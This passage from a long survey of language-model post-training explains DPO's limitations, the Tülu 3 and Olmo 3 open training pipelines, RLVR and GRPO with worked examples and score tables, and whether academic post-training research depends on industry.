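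Developers still used DPO in 2026, at least in published recipes. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), from September, describes DPO on Ai2's Olmo 3 preference data. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that only some parts of the network process each token. A straightforward DPO run made it less accurate, which didn't happen with an ordinary network. After the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the experts, DPO improved the answers without harming reasoning. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses DPO as a cheaper substitute for reinforcement learning in training agents that carry out research tasks. Open developers now usually treat DPO as one stage among several, but these examples don't show whether the leading companies still use it in their strongest models.

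### Training on answers the model did not write

PPO trains a model on answers it has just written, while DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, often written by other models. The DPO loss covers only the two answers in each pair, so training can shift probability from a rejected answer to a third answer that nobody has judged.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that can give only three answers and starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which the first answer beat the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second answer has a probability of zero, however the remaining probability is split between the other two. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time would therefore have the lowest possible loss. PPO could not produce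 that model, because the drift penalty rules out any answer that the starting model would never give.

That example relies on a starting probability of exactly zero. Real language models give every text some probability, and the Stanford proof assumes this. But the researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University, also trained small networks on an invented problem with eight prompts and eight answers, using data that covered only some of the possible pairs. DPO raised the probability of one unjudged answer from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such answers rare and learned the right ones. So the problem can occur even when the starting probability isn't zero, although a chatbot can write far more than eight answers.

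The obvious remedy is to collect new pairs from the model as it improves. The Stanford paper recommends that the starting model write the answers, and describes reusing public datasets as a practical compromise. Meta ran six rounds of fine-tuning and DPO, each using mainly the latest comparisons, which came from the best models of earlier rounds. For OffSeeker, the fine-tuned model made several attempts at each task, an LLM judge scored them, and the developers paired the two best with the two worst to get about 21,000 pairs. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), fresh data can expose ranking mistakes that are hard to notice with fixed comparisons. However, the developer again has to generate answers and have people or a model judge them.

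Olmo 3 showed that fixed data from other models can still work well. Ai2 generated its pairs of answers with two Qwen3 models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion. When Ai2 fine-tuned a development version of Olmo 3 on the larger model's answers alone, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When Ai2 instead used DPO to train it to prefer those same answers to the smaller model's, the score rose to 72.9. The theory behind this, called delta learning, is that the gap in quality between two answers matters more than how good either one is.

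*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that this approach doesn't always work so well. The experiments used a one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model and five pairs of generating models. The average gain across seven tests was only 0.55 percentage points, compared with 3.18 for the mixed dataset Ai2 designed for the model. Qwen3 models of the same two sizes that Ai2 used for Olmo 3 gave a gain of 0.17 points. A wide gap between two models evidently isn't enough, and the variety of the answers may also matter.

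### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

Another weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers. In the worked example, the chosen answer rose by 2 and the rejected one fell by 1. If the chosen answer had instead fallen by 1 and the rejected one by 4, the difference would still be 3, the margin 0.3 and the loss 0.554, even though the model would have become less likely to give the answer that people preferred.

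To address the problem, Meta's researchers added a term to the loss, with a weight of 0.2, that directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen answer, much as supervised fine-tuning does. They also left formatting tokens out of the calculation. Those tokens occur in both answers, so DPO was pushing their probability up and down at once, and Meta suspected that this was why some models repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. The developers of Ling, a mixture-of-experts model with about 300 billion parameters, added a similar term, according to *Every FLOP Counts* (2025).

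A drop in the chosen answer's probability can be harmless, because that answer is only the better of two and the model may be able to write something better than either. Olmo 3 got worse when it imitated its chosen answers, so there was little reason to make those exact texts more likely. The drop is harmful if the probability shifts to worse answers, which DPO's loss doesn't directly prevent.

### Results against PPO

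Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO in all their tests, which ranged from dialogue to programming contests and used models with up to 34 billion parameters. They argue that earlier academic comparisons had set PPO up badly. PPO did much better with bigger batches of data, rescaled estimates of each answer's advantage, and a reference model that slowly followed the model in training. A bad setup may be why the Stanford team's borrowed PPO model did so poorly at dialogue.

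Meta reached the opposite conclusion, at a much larger scale. Both results could be right. Meta gave DPO new comparisons in every round, which reduces the disadvantage Xu and colleagues identified. Programming also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because tests can check each new attempt. The evidence fits the view that a well-tuned PPO can do better when rewards are reliable and the developer can afford it, while DPO gets much of the benefit for less money and effort, which is often more useful to a university group.

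### One score behind every comparison

The derivation assumes that each answer has a single score and that all comparisons reflect these scores. People don't always behave that way. They disagree with each other, and one person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can make each of those three preferences more likely than its reverse.

Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a blunt answer and 40% prefer a gentle one. The Bradley–Terry model treats this as a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, as if everyone had the same mild preference. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the best model according to the formula gives the blunt answer 98% of the time, even though 40% of labellers prefer the gentle one. Liu and colleagues also warn that standard DPO can skew a model towards the majority. They describe several attempts to fix this, including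 MinMax-DPO, which tries to limit how badly any one group does. Another method, IPO, doesn't assume that each answer has a score, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026).

DPO inherited this assumption from reinforcement learning from human feedback. Both methods maximise the same quantity, and reinforcement learning would also reach 98% if it worked perfectly, so switching back to PPO wouldn't help the minority.

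DPO also takes the labels as given. It treats a pair the same whether the chosen answer was far better or barely better, so Meta asked its annotators how strong each preference was and discarded the pairs with weak preferences. The criterion for "better" also varies between datasets. In Zephyr's data, the chosen answer had a higher average rating from GPT-4 for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. In Olmo 3's data for reasoning models, the chosen answer came from the larger of two models. Maiya and colleagues used DPO to instil personas, so they chose the answer that was in character.

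## Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: complete open post-training pipelines

DPO replaces one part of post-training. To make a general assistant, developers also have to collect prompts, get good answers to them, order the training stages and test the result. The stages all change the same parameters, so training one skill can damage another.

Ai2 ran into this problem while preparing data for its Olmo 3 models. Its researchers fine-tuned an older Olmo model on a basic mix of 100,000 examples, then repeated the run several times, each time adding examples of one kind. These are some of the scores from *Olmo 3*:

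| Examples added | Exact instructions | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 6.6 | 23.2 |
| Exact instructions | 74.1 | 7.9 | 14.6 |
| Mathematics | 54.0 | 14.2 | 18.3 |
| Safety | 56.0 | 6.5 | 14.0 |
| Real conversations | 59.7 | 6.9 | 23.2 |

Training on examples of following exact instructions raised the model's score on that skill by 12 points but lowered its coding score by almost 9. Mathematics examples more than doubled the mathematics score but made the model worse at following instructions. The runs were small, so a difference of a point or two means little, but some of the drops are too large to ignore.

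No theory predicts which data mixture will work, so developers train many models and run every evaluation on each one. This takes more people than inventing a loss function. Six people wrote the DPO paper, while Tülu 3 has 23 authors and Olmo 3 has almost 70.

### Tülu 3: prompts, tests and supervised fine-tuning

Ai2 and the University of Washington released Tülu 3 in November 2024. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and published the data, code, settings and the model after each stage. In January 2025 they applied the recipe to the 405-billion-parameter Llama. Tülu 3's authors included Yizhong Wang, who had led Self-Instruct, and Nathan Lambert.

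The team first listed the skills it wanted, such as mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and following exact instructions, and chose tests for each. It used one set of tests to guide development and held back a second set until the recipe was finished. If the models had improved only on the first set, this would have shown that the team had fitted the recipe to those tests.

Many of the prompts came from public collections, including real conversations from WildChat. For skills that these covered poorly, the team had models write new prompts. A model asked repeatedly for mathematics problems tends to produce the same few. To get more variety, each request described an imaginary person and asked for a problem that this person might pose. For example, a chemist might ask about diluting a solution, and a shopkeeper about discounts.

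The team then removed test questions from the training data. Public datasets often contain them, which lets a model score well from memory. The team searched for sequences of eight tokens that a test question shared with a training example, and counted a match when these sequences covered at least half of the question. Popular datasets that failed this check included Evol CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises that contained questions from the coding test HumanEval, and NuminaMath, which contained questions from the mathematics test MATH. The team published cleaned copies of both.

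The final set for supervised fine-tuning had 939,344 examples. A little over a third were mathematics, about 15% were coding and about 12% concerned safety. When the team left out the safety examples, the model's safety scores fell but its other scores stayed about the same. In the later Olmo experiment, by contrast, safety examples hurt coding. Whether safety examples interfere with other skills apparently depends on the base model and the rest of the mix, which limits how far one group can rely on another's findings about data. Fine-tuning took six hours on 32 GPUs for the smaller model and 50 hours on 64 GPUs for the larger one.

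### Preference pairs from the model's own answers

For the second stage, the team collected four answers to each prompt from open and proprietary models. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. As in Zephyr's data, the team used the highest-rated answer as the chosen response and a lower-rated one as the rejected response.

The team also made pairs in which one answer came from the fine-tuned Tülu 3 model. This partly addresses DPO's weakness with answers the model did not write. When the rejected answer is the model's own, training lowers the probability of a mistake the model actually makes. Combining these pairs with pairs written entirely by other models improved the results. Adding new prompts also improved them, and helped more than adding further pairs for the same prompts.

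The team trained the 8-billion-parameter model on about 270,000 preference pairs and the 70-billion one on about 335,000. They used a version of DPO that divides each answer's change in log-probability by the answer's length in tokens. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01. A 400-token answer then gains 4 in total and a 50-token answer gains 0.5, so standard DPO counts the long answer's gain as eight times as large. After division by length, both gain 0.01. LLM judges often give long answers higher ratings, so without this correction a model can learn to write longer answers even when the extra length doesn't improve them.

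The team also tried PPO with a learned reward model at this stage. It did about as well as standard DPO, but a run took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with four hours on one machine for DPO. The team had not tuned PPO carefully, so the experiment is stronger evidence of how much compute each algorithm needs than of which one performs better.

### How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

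The last stage, RLVR, applies to prompts whose answers a program can check. The quantity to maximise is nearly the same as in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, averaged over the answers the model writes:

v(x, y) − β · log( P_new(y | x) / P_start(y | x) )

where v(x, y) = 10 if answer y to prompt x passes the check, and 0 if it does not.

The program's verdict, v, replaces the reward model's score. P_start is now the model after DPO, and β again controls how far training can move the model from P_start.

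For example, the prompt might be "A bakery fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 75 rolls. How many are left?" The model writes that 12 × 8 = 96 and 96 − 75 = 21, and concludes, "There are 21 rolls left." A short program extracts the last number in the answer and compares it with the stored solution. Both are 21, so v is 10. If β is 0.05 and the answer is now 55 times as likely as under the starting model, the penalty is 0.05 × log 55, or 0.2, and the total is 9.8. An answer ending in 19 would get 0, minus its own penalty.

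PPO then compares the reward with the one its critic network predicted. If the model solves problems like this 60% of the time, a good critic predicts about 6. The correct answer scored about 4 points more than that, so PPO makes its tokens more likely, whereas a wrong answer would score about 6 points less and its tokens would become less likely. The check doesn't identify the step that caused a wrong answer, so the model learns to avoid such errors only over many attempts, as habits that often lead to the right number become more common.

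This check is crude because it uses only the last number in the response. It gives full reward to muddled working that happens to end with 21, and none to a correct answer that adds "They would fit on 3 trays".

Tülu 3's RLVR data had about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics, split evenly between the school problems of GSM8K and the competition problems of MATH. The other half were instructions with constraints that a few lines of code can check, such as a request for an answer in at least three paragraphs without any commas. These checks don't measure the quality of the writing.

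The team found that adding a reward model's score to the program's score made the results worse, and that the drift penalty was still necessary. When the penalty's weight, β, was small, the reward kept rising during training while the model's average score across the whole test suite fell.

### What each stage contributed

These are the scores that Ai2 published with the smaller model. Meta's own assistant, Llama 3.1 Instruct, is in the last column:

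| Test | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 tests | 60.4 | 64.4 | 64.8 | 62.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 83.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 42.5 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 81.4 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 82.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general chat) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 24.2 |
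| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 75.2 |

DPO contributed most of the improvement after fine-tuning. RLVR raised the scores it targeted by one to three points but barely changed the average. Coding and safety scores ended lower than they were after fine-tuning, so the full recipe still improved some skills at the expense of others.

The comparison with Llama 3.1 Instruct is the most informative because Ai2 and Meta started from the same base model and only their post-training differed. The larger Tülu 3 also outscored Meta's version, averaging 76.0 against 73.4, and it beat GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the small proprietary models of the time. Part of the lead over Meta came from safety tests, on which Meta's models scored poorly. Without those tests, the smaller Tülu 3's lead shrinks from 2.6 points to 2.0.

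Comparisons with other developers' models are less reliable. Much of Tülu 3's apparent lead over Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B evidently came from how Ai2 asked the questions. In the same published scores, Qwen got only 14.8 on MATH and 21.7 on BigBenchHard, a set of reasoning puzzles, and averaged 57.8. *Olmo 3* reports scores of 71.0 and 68.8 for the same Qwen model, which Ai2 measured a year later with different test settings. With those two scores, Qwen's average in the earlier table would be 66.4, above Tülu 3's 64.8, though Tülu 3's scores might have changed under the new settings too.

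The exact-instruction scores also call for caution, because training used the same kinds of constraints as IFEval. When the team wrote a new test with other kinds of constraints, all the models it tried did much worse. They had partly learned to satisfy particular constraints, but had learned much less about satisfying constraints in general.

The team also described two methods that hadn't reliably helped. In online DPO, the model writes new answers during training and a reward model labels them. This did little or nothing for mathematics. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge picks the best, and fine-tuning starts again with those. The gains were too small to justify the extra computation. Meta had used rejection sampling successfully in Llama 3, so Ai2's result is probably due to its own data and judges. Reporting such failures still saves other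 groups time, because published papers seldom include them.

Developers have reused parts of the Tülu 3 recipe in later models. Hugging Face used the Tülu 3 preference data to train SmolLM3 in 2025, and much of Olmo 3's data came from Tülu 3's prompts. This influence is slower and less visible than DPO's because developers tend to borrow a dataset or tool and change the rest.

### Earlier checkable rewards, and DeepSeek-R1

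Learning from checkable answers is older than Tülu 3. In 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google introduced STaR, a method in which a model writes out its reasoning on questions with known answers and is then fine-tuned on the reasoning that led to the right answer. The same year, Salesforce researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to write programs, with the results of automatic tests as the reward. In October 2024, a month before Tülu 3, a group centred on the Mila institute in Montreal published VinePPO, which rewarded a model for correct answers to the same two sets of mathematics problems as Tülu 3. By then OpenAI had also announced o1, a model trained to reason using large-scale reinforcement learning, but it kept the recipe private.

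Tülu 3 took an existing idea, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), made it the last stage of a general assistant's training recipe, and extended it from mathematics to instruction following. The release included code and data that anyone could use. Judging by Tülu 3's scores alone, a reader might have thought RLVR was a minor final step that added a point or two.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that reinforcement learning could do much more. It trained R1-Zero from a base model with 671 billion parameters, without supervised fine-tuning first, using simple rules to reward correct answers and reasoning in the required format. The model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and go back to fix mistakes, although no example had taught it to.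 But its answers also mixed languages and were hard to read, so for the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added supervised fine-tuning before and between rounds of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek had a stronger base model than Ai2, trained for much longer and let the model write thousands of tokens of reasoning. Any of these differences could explain why DeepSeek saw a larger effect. When Ai2 applied its recipe to the 405-billion-parameter Llama, RLVR improved the MATH score more than it had on the smaller models, which suggests the strength of the base model matters.

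R1 appeared only two months after Tülu 3, and DeepSeek trained it with an algorithm it had published early in 2024, so R1 is very unlikely to have grown out of Ai2's work. A nonprofit institute and a university gave the field the method's name and an early open implementation, but companies produced the result that led to its wide adoption. RLVR is therefore a weaker example than DPO of academics originating methods that others adopt.

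### Olmo 3: three kinds of model from one base

Tülu 3 depended on a base model whose training data Meta had not released. Ai2 removed that dependence with Olmo 3, which it released on November 20, 2025, according to Ai2's *Latest research*. Ai2 trained the 7- and 32-billion-parameter base models itself and published the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage, which makes Olmo 3 a fully open model. Ai2 (2025) reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, put the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version first in its openness index.

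*Olmo 3* describes three models post-trained from the same base. Olmo 3 Think writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Olmo 3 Instruct answers straight away and can call outside tools such as a search engine. Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which is meant for research, was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without fine-tuning or DPO, as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero.

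RL-Zero addresses a weakness in research on RLVR. Most open studies had started from models such as Qwen, whose training data is secret. If that data contained the test questions, almost any further training could lead the model to produce memorised answers, and even meaningless rewards could appear to work as well as correct ones. Ai2 could search all of Olmo's training data and remove the overlap from the reinforcement learning data, so an improvement is much more likely to come from the rewards.

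The first 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days to make on 1,024 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Post-training took about nine of those days. Ai2 had worked out the recipe on models with seven billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the larger one. This supports using small models to develop post-training methods, at least across a fivefold difference in size.

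### The Dolci data and delta learning

Ai2 calls the Olmo 3 post-training data Dolci. The fine-tuning set for the smaller Think model has about 2.27 million examples, more than twice as many as Tülu 3's. About two thirds are mathematics and coding. Many of the problems came from the OpenThoughts project, and Ai2 used the same teacher model, QwQ-32B, to finish solutions that had been cut short. Ai2 used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher for ordinary conversation and safety prompts.

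Ai2 then filtered the answers. It ran programs against test cases and removed reasoning that broke off or repeated itself, as well as answers that mentioned other developers. Because several of the teacher models were Chinese, it also removed reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. To choose the mix, Ai2 started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added one kind of data at a time, as it did for Instruct. Nearly every kind helped on at least one test, so the final mix includes some of each.

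Ai2 created its preference data with delta learning, which pairs answers from a strong model and a weak one and needs no judge. It could not simply repeat the Tülu 3 procedure, which needs answers from many different models, because few open models at the time showed their full reasoning. Scott Geng and colleagues at the University of Washington and Ai2 had introduced delta learning earlier in 2025. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on pairs of answers from two smaller models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion. It matched Tülu 3, whose preference data had relied on GPT-4o. Imitation can't explain the result, because the trained model was stronger than either of the models it learned from. A likelier explanation is that it learned what made the better answer in each pair better, and could improve in the same way beyond the level of those answers.

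Ai2 trained the Think models with DPO on up to 200,000 preference pairs written by the two Qwen3 models. In Ai2's tests, Olmo 3 then solved more AIME problems even when it had 32 attempts at each, so it had learned to solve problems that it previously could not. If DPO had only made it more reliable at finding answers it already found some of the time, its success rate over many attempts should have stayed the same.

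The Instruct models needed different data. Ai2 added 200,000 simulated conversations in which a model calls tools, covering more than 42,000 functions, and about 29,000 in which a model used real search services. It combined the delta-learning pairs with pairs that a GPT model had judged, and adjusted the lengths of the answers to keep the model from becoming long-winded. Starting from the fine-tuned Think model instead of the base model raised Instruct's average over ten tests from 44.5 to 47.8, even though Instruct does not write out its reasoning.

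### The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning uses a modified form of DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Where PPO relies on a critic network, GRPO has the model write several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the prediction. In Ai2's version, the advantage of answer i, meaning how far it beat expectations, is

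A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is the reward for that answer and G is the number of answers in the group. Suppose the model answers the bakery question eight times and gets it right six times, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The average is 0.75, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Ai2 drops such groups and replaces them with others, so that each batch stays the same size.

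The original algorithm also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If seven of eight answers are right, the wrong one has an advantage of −0.875, which the division changes to −2.6. Questions that the model nearly always gets right, or nearly always gets wrong, therefore have an outsized effect. Ai2 left out the division and, following several recent recipes, also removed the drift penalty. Training was no less stable without the penalty. Tülu 3 had needed it a year earlier, but the two systems differ in too many ways to show why Olmo 3 did not.

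This stage used about 105,000 prompts for the Think models: roughly 30,000 each for mathematics and exact instructions, 23,000 for coding and 21,000 for general chat. In mathematics, a program checks whether the answer is equivalent to the stored one, so 0.5 and 1/2 both count. In coding, a program runs the model's code against test cases. Chat has no such test, so an LLM judge, Qwen3 32B, gives each response a score between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. The chat scores are therefore not verifiable in the original sense and depend partly on the judge's preferences.

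The chat prompts help preserve the model's other skills. When Ai2 trained a model on exact instructions alone, its IFEval score rose but its AlpacaEval score fell, probably because text can satisfy every constraint and still be a poor answer. Training on all four kinds of prompt together kept both scores high. The mixed run received lower rewards during training than runs on a single subject, but it scored as well or better on the tests. Ai2 suspects that variety makes it harder for a model to exploit the quirks of any one check.

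Most of the computing went into writing answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. For the larger model, 20 machines wrote answers while eight did the training, and those eight still spent three quarters of their time waiting. Ai2 rewrote the software so that a machine starts a new answer as soon as it finishes one and receives updated parameters without stopping. In a benchmark, these and related changes raised the speed from 881 to 2,949 tokens a second. The new software cut a run on the smaller model from about 15 days to six. Speedups like these let a group without a company's budget run more experiments.

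### Olmo 3 against its rivals at the end of 2025

After the November release, Ai2 continued its best reinforcement learning run on the larger model for another 21 days on 224 graphics processors, which at $2 an hour would cost about $226,000. It released the result in December as Olmo 3.1 Think. These were the scores of the 32-billion-parameter Think model after each stage, with two rivals of the time:

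| Test | Fine-tuning | DPO | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3.1 | Qwen 3 32B | K2-V2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 88.3 | 79.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 | 78.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 88.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 75.6 | – |

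K2-V2, a fully open model from LLM360, a project based at a university in Abu Dhabi, has more than twice as many parameters as Olmo 3.1. Olmo 3.1 beat it in mathematics and coding but trailed it in knowledge. Qwen 3 has open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model, but Alibaba kept its training data private. Olmo 3.1 trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3 and scored higher in competition mathematics but lower in logic, coding and knowledge. When Ai2 repeated tests, scores typically varied by about half a point on AIME and 1.2 points on AlpacaEval, so most of these differences are real.

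The model improved most at following new kinds of instruction. On IFBench, whose constraints do not appear in training, it scored 37.0 after fine-tuning, 47.6 at the November release and 68.1 after the extra three weeks, compared with 37.3 for Qwen 3. Tülu 3 had struggled with unfamiliar constraints. Olmo 3 was trained on more varied constraints, with up to five in a prompt, and followed unfamiliar ones much better. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train behaviour that generalises, though a program could check all of these constraints.

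In general chat, by contrast, DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by more than nine points, and reinforcement learning then reversed the entire gain. The mixed prompts had protected this score in the smaller model, but evidently not in the larger model's longest run. Ai2 stopped training at 2,300 steps because it ran out of computing time, while some scores were still rising.

Instruct gained even more from the later stages. The 32-billion-parameter version, also released as 3.1, scored 8.2 on AIME 2025 after fine-tuning, 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning was now producing much of Ai2's progress in mathematics, a year after RLVR had added a point or two to Tülu 3. For comparison, Qwen 3 32B scored 21.3 with reasoning mode off, a newer Qwen model of the same size that also handles images scored 64.2, and Apertus, a fully open 70-billion-parameter model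 from Swiss universities, scored 0.1.

### DR Tulu 2

Ai2's recent post-training work includes agents that carry out long tasks. Two days before Olmo 3, it released DR Tulu, a "deep research" model that searches for sources, reads them and writes a long answer with citations. The announcement quoted in Price (2025), *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2) Releases DR-Tulu*, describes it as the first open model trained directly for such answers, through supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The developers kept training it for months, and its Hugging Face page, rl-research's *DR Tulu-8B*, lists versions from 1,000, 1,900 and 4,000 training steps, the last from February 2026.

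Its successor, DR Tulu 2, came out on December 1, 2026. The model has only four billion parameters, and Ai2 trained it without distillation. According to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, it set a record for open research agents on nine of ten benchmarks, which cover general, financial and scientific questions. On average it beat Tongyi DeepResearch, the strongest earlier open agent, by 9.7 points. It also beat an agent built on the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super by more than 8 points.

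The main obstacle had been the cost of searching. A single attempt at a research question can take more than 100 searches, and a training run takes about 10 million. Commercial search services charge for each search and limit how many a customer can send per second. Each training run for the original DR Tulu cost about $5,000 in search fees, and these limits slowed training more than any shortage of computing power did.

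Ai2 reduced the fees and delays of web search during training by moving the search engine inside the training system. Its software, DR-Anything, takes a collection of documents and a few seeds, such as names or facts, and builds a private search engine, a set of research questions, and criteria for grading the answers. In Ai2's comparison, search fees fell from $4,548 to $17.52, and the average time each attempt spent waiting for results fell from 186 seconds to less than one. Ai2 could therefore train the model on harder questions, with up to 150 tool calls per attempt, compared with as few as ten for some earlier open agents. The trained model worked just as well on the live web.

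The idea is similar to Self-Instruct, but it generates a whole practice environment from a few seeds, whereas Self-Instruct generated only instructions and answers. Ai2 released the software, the environments and the model. In its experiments, as few as 100 questions improved an agent at a new kind of research task, so a university group with a specialised document collection could train an agent for its own field.

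## How far these results are academic and independent of industry

Ai2 built DR Tulu 2 without a teacher model and trained it without a commercial search service. Earlier open recipes relied much more heavily on companies. The second premise of the argument is that the academics' success was their own to a meaningful degree and that the conditions behind it still hold. One part can be true without the other, since a university group might deserve full credit for a method it could no longer afford to develop.

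### Where the methods came from

These are the origins of six of the main methods:

| Method | Who published it | Year |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | OpenAI and DeepMind, then OpenAI for language models | 2017, 2019 |
| Self-Instruct | University of Washington, with other universities and Ai2 | 2022 |
| Constitutional AI | Anthropic | 2022 |
| DPO | Stanford University | 2023 |
| GRPO | DeepSeek | 2024 |
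| RLVR (the name and an open recipe) | Ai2 and the University of Washington | 2024 |

In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and a model, rather than a human labeller, chooses the better of two answers.

Companies published half of these methods, and the other half build on company work. DPO has the same objective as OpenAI's reinforcement learning, Self-Instruct ran on GPT-3, and RLVR replaces InstructGPT's reward model with a program. Ideas also passed from universities to companies. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas were training software agents on human ratings in 2008, and a Tsinghua University student was lead author on the GRPO paper while interning at DeepSeek.

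Open groups were well behind the companies until 2023. The announcement essay *Tülu 3* says that they struggled to identify or reproduce the companies' basic techniques and could not afford to spend as much on data. It describes DPO as the first real shift.

University researchers invented DPO, and a leading company then used it on a very large model. This shows that academic methods can reach industry, but not how often they do. A list of successes leaves out the many methods that nobody took up. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) announces a software library with more than 75 post-training methods, and these are only the ones somebody thought worth adding. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces recipes from InstructGPT to mid-2026, and those recipes use about half a dozen methods.

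The list probably also gives academics too large a share of the inventions, because it is drawn from publications. Academics publish nearly everything that works, while companies keep some methods secret. OpenAI had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning before Ai2 coined the term RLVR, and outsiders don't know how much earlier OpenAI had a similar method.

Successes can also be temporary. In the survey by Lambert and Timbers, DPO is a stage in Llama 3, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, but the summaries of the six company recipes from 2026 don't mention it. The summaries are short and could omit a minor stage, but they suggest that DPO now matters more to open developers than to companies with the money for large-scale reinforcement learning.

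### Base models

Tülu 3 started from Meta's Llama 3.1, so Meta had already done the most expensive part of the work. This approach is possible only while companies keep releasing base models. According to the release announcement for *Olmo 3*, Alibaba released a finished Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters but withheld the base version, probably for competitive reasons.

Ai2 trained the Olmo base models from scratch and published the data and code, as other groups have done with their own models. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) lists the nonprofit EleutherAI, whose Pythia model the Stanford team used in its DPO experiments, along with Hugging Face and the Marin project, which developed around Stanford.

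These groups can train base models partly because the raw text is public. David Hall of Open Athena, which develops Marin with Stanford, describes in *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) how much developers rely on collections that people built for other reasons. One of these, Common Crawl, has archived web pages since 2007 and now holds about 10 petabytes. It supplied about 60% of GPT-3's training data.

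An institute can therefore do without a company's base model, though training something like Olmo 3 costs a few million dollars. Most university departments can't afford that, but they can download Olmo, and they can keep using any model already released, whatever its developer decides later. For research on training methods, dependence on companies' base models is the easiest of the dependencies to remove.

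### Teachers and practice tasks

Ai2 trained its own base model for Olmo 3, but it trained the Think and Instruct versions on the output of leading open and closed models. Alibaba made both of the models that generated the responses in its preference pairs. The amount of model-generated text in open post-training recipes has grown quickly. Lambert estimates that Tülu 3's fine-tuning data came to about 500 million tokens, fifty times as much as Alpaca's, and that the OpenThoughts set a year later was twenty times larger than Tülu 3's.

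Companies also train models on other models' answers, but they can use models they built themselves. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi generated the fine-tuning answers for its MiMo-V2-Flash model with specialist models it had trained, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). If every company stopped releasing models and selling access to them, Xiaomi could keep generating answers with its own new models, while Ai2 would be limited to the models it already had.

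Answers borrowed from teacher models don't explain everything Ai2 achieved. In the delta learning work, the student model ended up better than either of the models that wrote its training data, and the RL-Zero models had no teacher. Ai2 also had to work out for itself which data and training stages worked. But dependence on teacher models could matter more for values than for mathematics, because a program can check mathematical solutions, but a student can pick up its teacher's opinions without anyone noticing. This seems to have happened when researchers fine-tuned a model on GPT-3.5's cautious answers.

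Reinforcement learning needs fewer borrowed answers but many more practice tasks. Hall argues that there is no public stock of these tasks comparable to that of text. A task for an agent has four parts: an environment to act in, a request, tools, and a grader that checks the result. In software, the environment is a program's code at some past date, the request is a bug report, and the grader is the tests that the eventual fix had to pass.

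Even software projects, which keep unusually good records, yield few usable tasks. SWE-bench, an academic benchmark, started with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 projects. Only 11,407 had a linked bug report and a changed test, and 2,294 of those still ran. OpenAI then paid 93 developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. They flagged more than two thirds as unfair, unclear or otherwise faulty, and OpenAI kept 500. A later audit found that about a sixth of those 500 were broken.

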